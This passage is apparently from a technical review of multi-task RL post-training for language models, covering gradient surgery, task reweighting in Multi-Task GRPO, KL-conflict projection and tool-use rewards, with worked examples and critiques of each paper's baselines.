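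On Qwen, modular surgery's advantage over plain mixing shrinks when instruction following is added as a third domain. Plain mixing averages 44.6, modular surgery 45.0 and whole-model surgery 43.0. Adding the domain raised the plain-mixing average by 4.2 points, almost as much as modular surgery did with two domains, but it also added training data. On Llama, surgery still helps with three domains. Plain mixing averages 27.3, whole-model surgery 30.3 and modular surgery 32.6.

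Cai and colleagues only partly tuned the plain mixing baseline. They tried mathematics-to-chat ratios of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1 on Qwen, but did not report a search over loss weights, learning rates and KL penalties. They also tested another form of reweighting, normalizing advantages within each task, which scored 41.9 on Qwen. Their main tables give one score per method with no spread across seeds. In a run with twice as many steps, they compared modular surgery with sequential training but not with plain mixing.

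In an ablation, leaving the normalization layers out of the gradient surgery sharply reduced performance in both mathematics and chat, although these layers contain the fewest parameters of the module types tested. Cai and colleagues suggest that conflicts in these layers have an unusually large effect on behavior. Variation between runs could also explain the drop, and only runs with more seeds would distinguish the two explanations.

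### Giving more weight to the weakest task

*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) changes how much each task contributes to the batch and does not modify the gradients themselves. It starts from the goal of maximizing the worst task's score instead of the average. In the shared-logit example, this would give a 50/50 policy even when prompt A is three times as frequent, because moving toward either target lowers the other prompt's score. It would also select the policy that scores $(0.4, 0.4)$, which maximizing a weighted average cannot do.

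The algorithm keeps a weight $z_k$ for each task and lowers its logit in proportion to

$$z_k\Big(s_k - \sum_j z_j s_j\Big), \qquad s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the task's reward, $I_k$ its latest improvement and $\lambda$ a constant. A task that scores below the weighted average of $s$ gains weight. If three equally weighted tasks have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, no recent improvement and $\lambda = 1$, one update with a step size of 1 changes their weights to 29.7%, 34.0% and 36.3%.

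Ramesh and colleagues added the improvement term because rewards alone made the weights unstable. Nearly all the weight went to the worst task until another became worse, and one task got almost none after the early steps. They also avoided using the GRPO loss to measure how well a task is doing, since it can be zero both when all responses are wrong and when all are right. GradNorm with a positive exponent would have the same problem, because it uses the loss to measure progress.

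The tasks' shares of the update may also differ from the chosen weights, because some prompts give no gradient. If this is true of 80% of one task's prompts and 20% of another's, sampling the two equally means that only 20% of the useful prompts come from the first task. Ramesh and colleagues therefore discard prompts without a gradient and keep sampling until the remaining batch has the intended proportions. In this example, they would have to sample an average of five prompts for each useful one from the first task, and 1.25 for each from the second.

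They tested the method on easy, medium and hard versions of Countdown, logic puzzles and ARC, in which a model infers a rule from examples, for nine tasks in all. With $\lambda = 1.2$, the worst-task accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B was 46.3%, which was 16 percentage points above GRPO's and 6 points above that of DAPO, a GRPO variant that also discards prompts without a gradient. The best sequential run reached 41.1%. Each version has 200 test problems, so sampling error alone is about 3.5 points for a single score, and the advantage over DAPO is uncertain.

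Larger values of $\lambda$ raised the worst score but lowered the average. With smaller values, the method scored higher than DAPO on the hard versions and lower on the easy ones, a trade-off similar to the one in pass@k training. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B with mathematics, ARC and science questions, the method reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25.0% in about 5.5 hours, compared with 13.3 hours for DAPO.

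The GRPO and DAPO baselines sampled tasks uniformly, and two further baselines used an adaptive curriculum that favors tasks with large advantages. None used fixed, unequal weights chosen by trial runs. The comparison therefore supports giving weak tasks more weight, but it doesn't show that the weights need to change during training.

### Projection between two objectives on the same prompt

Other tests use projection for disagreements within a prompt. Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, apply it to the reward gradient and the gradient of the KL penalty. Their method, Probabilistic Conflict Resolution, allows for noise by removing only a fraction $s$ of the conflicting component:

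$$g_{\text{final}} = g_{\text{reward}} - s\,\frac{\langle g_{\text{reward}}, g_{\text{KL}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{KL}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{KL}}, \qquad s = \frac{1/\sigma^2_{\text{KL}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{reward}} + 1/\sigma^2_{\text{KL}}}.$$

The variances $\sigma^2$ measure the noise in each gradient. If the reward gradient has four times the variance of the KL gradient, the rule removes 80% of the conflict. Qiang and colleagues prove that this fraction minimizes the expected squared error, but they assume that the right amount of movement against the penalty has the same variance as the noise in the KL gradient. That noise reflects how precisely one can measure the penalty, which is a separate question from how much departure the penalty should permit.

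The rule also changes the target. The policy normally stops at the tilted target because the reward and penalty gradients cancel exactly there. For a policy with a single logit, the rule leaves $1 - s$ times the reward gradient and no pull back toward the reference, so the policy would move past its target. The rule as stated also doesn't contain $\beta$, but Qiang and colleagues apply it only to the feed-forward layers and keep the ordinary penalized update elsewhere, so $\beta$ still has some influence.

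Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the method scored 2.5 to 2.7 points above GRPO on each of three models (67.6% against 65.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model). The main comparison omits PCGrad and the spread across seeds. In an ablation, the adaptive fraction beat fixed values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In a separate analysis, Qiang and colleagues varied $\beta$ for ordinary GRPO and report that their method achieved a better combination of mathematics accuracy and general language modeling than any of these runs. This sweep over $\beta$ is a fairer baseline than a single untuned sum, although it tunes the balance between reward and penalty rather than between prompts.

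Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPDisCo*, use projection to train an agent that finds and calls external tools. One reward scores the agent's written reasoning and another scores its tool calls. Each reward applies only to the tokens it scores, and PCGrad combines the resulting gradients. They trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on 95 tasks.

| Version | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
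| Before training | 15 | 15.8% |
| Separate rewards, no surgery | 21 | 22.1% |
| Combined reward on all tokens | 23 | 24.2% |
| Separate rewards with surgery | 25 | 26.3% |

Surgery adds four completed tasks. Completed travel tasks rise from one to six out of 12, while the other categories together lose one. The full method completes only two more tasks than training with a combined reward, and Du and colleagues did not report a search over the relative weights of the two rewards. The results come from single runs on live servers, whose behavior can change. With surgery, the accumulated measured conflict between gradients was lower than without it for much of training but higher near the end. Du and colleagues note that this would be consistent with correct projections if they measured the gradients before projecting them.

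### From a few tasks to thousands of prompts

None of these experiments applies gradient surgery to individual prompts, where most of the interference described earlier takes place. One obstacle is the number of pairs, which is 2,016 for a batch of 64 prompts and almost two million for a set of 2,000 problems. PCGrad's guarantee for two tasks also fails for three or more, because removing a conflict with one gradient can bring back a conflict with another. If three gradients of length 1 are 120 degrees apart, projecting the first against the second and then the third leaves it with an inner product of −0.375 with the second.

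Memory is another obstacle. At two bytes per number, one gradient for a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so 64 separate gradients take up 896 gigabytes. Cai and colleagues report that gradient surgery took only about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run and that splitting the gradients among processors kept memory use manageable, but they needed only one gradient per domain rather than one per prompt.

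Liu and colleagues reduce the computation CAGrad needs by computing separate gradients for a random subset of tasks and treating the rest as a single task. The convergence guarantee still holds because the step stays close to the average gradient. But if each prompt were a task, most prompts would be outside the subset at any given step, and the method would not protect them individually from interference.

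Noise is worse for single prompts than for domains, since each prompt's gradient comes from perhaps eight responses. Suppose 64 prompts have unrelated gradients of equal length, and chance makes half of all pairs conflict with a cosine of about −0.001. PCGrad then raises every gradient's weight by about 3%, which hardly changes the direction of the sum. But if one prompt's gradient were 25 times shorter than the others, the same noise would raise its weight by roughly 80%, even though it doesn't truly conflict with any of them. This might happen to help hard problems, but a developer could give them more weight directly.

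Adam can undo the projection or make it irrelevant. In the worked example, Adam's first step is along $(1, 1)$ whether it receives PCGrad's sum or the plain sum. If B's gradient is instead $(-0.8, 0.6)$, PCGrad's sum is $(1.08, 2.04)$, which would help both tasks. But Adam's first step is again along $(1, 1)$, which has an inner product of −0.2 with B's gradient and so harms B. Protecting B would require checking for conflict after Adam's rescaling.

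A practical compromise would be to group prompts by domain or current success rate and compare only the groups' averaged gradients. But averaging hides conflicts within a group, so this would not reduce interference between two prompts with similar wording and opposite rewards if they were in the same group.

Changing the composition of the batch takes less computation because it requires no separate gradients. Including more prompts from a domain where the model is weak gives that domain more weight, and keeping some from a domain the model has already learned helps prevent forgetting. The results on Qwen with instruction following suggest that the choice of domains can matter as much as gradient surgery. Giving more weight to the wrong tasks can still hurt performance, as Wu and colleagues found when they sampled tasks with larger gradients more often.

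Whether prompts share an update also matters slightly. A step for A followed by one for B is different from a single step along their sum, because the second gradient is computed after the weights have moved. Averaged over both orders, and for plain gradient steps with learning rate $\eta$, the difference is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, \nabla_\theta \langle g_A, g_B\rangle + O(\eta^3),$$

which moves the weights toward settings where the two gradients agree more. Shigida and Yu (2025), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*, derive a similar term for alternating between good and bad responses. In a preliminary experiment on Llama3-8B-Instruct with stored mathematics solutions, the combined updates diverged but the alternating ones did not. However, the alternating run used half the learning rate, which could have prevented the divergence by itself.
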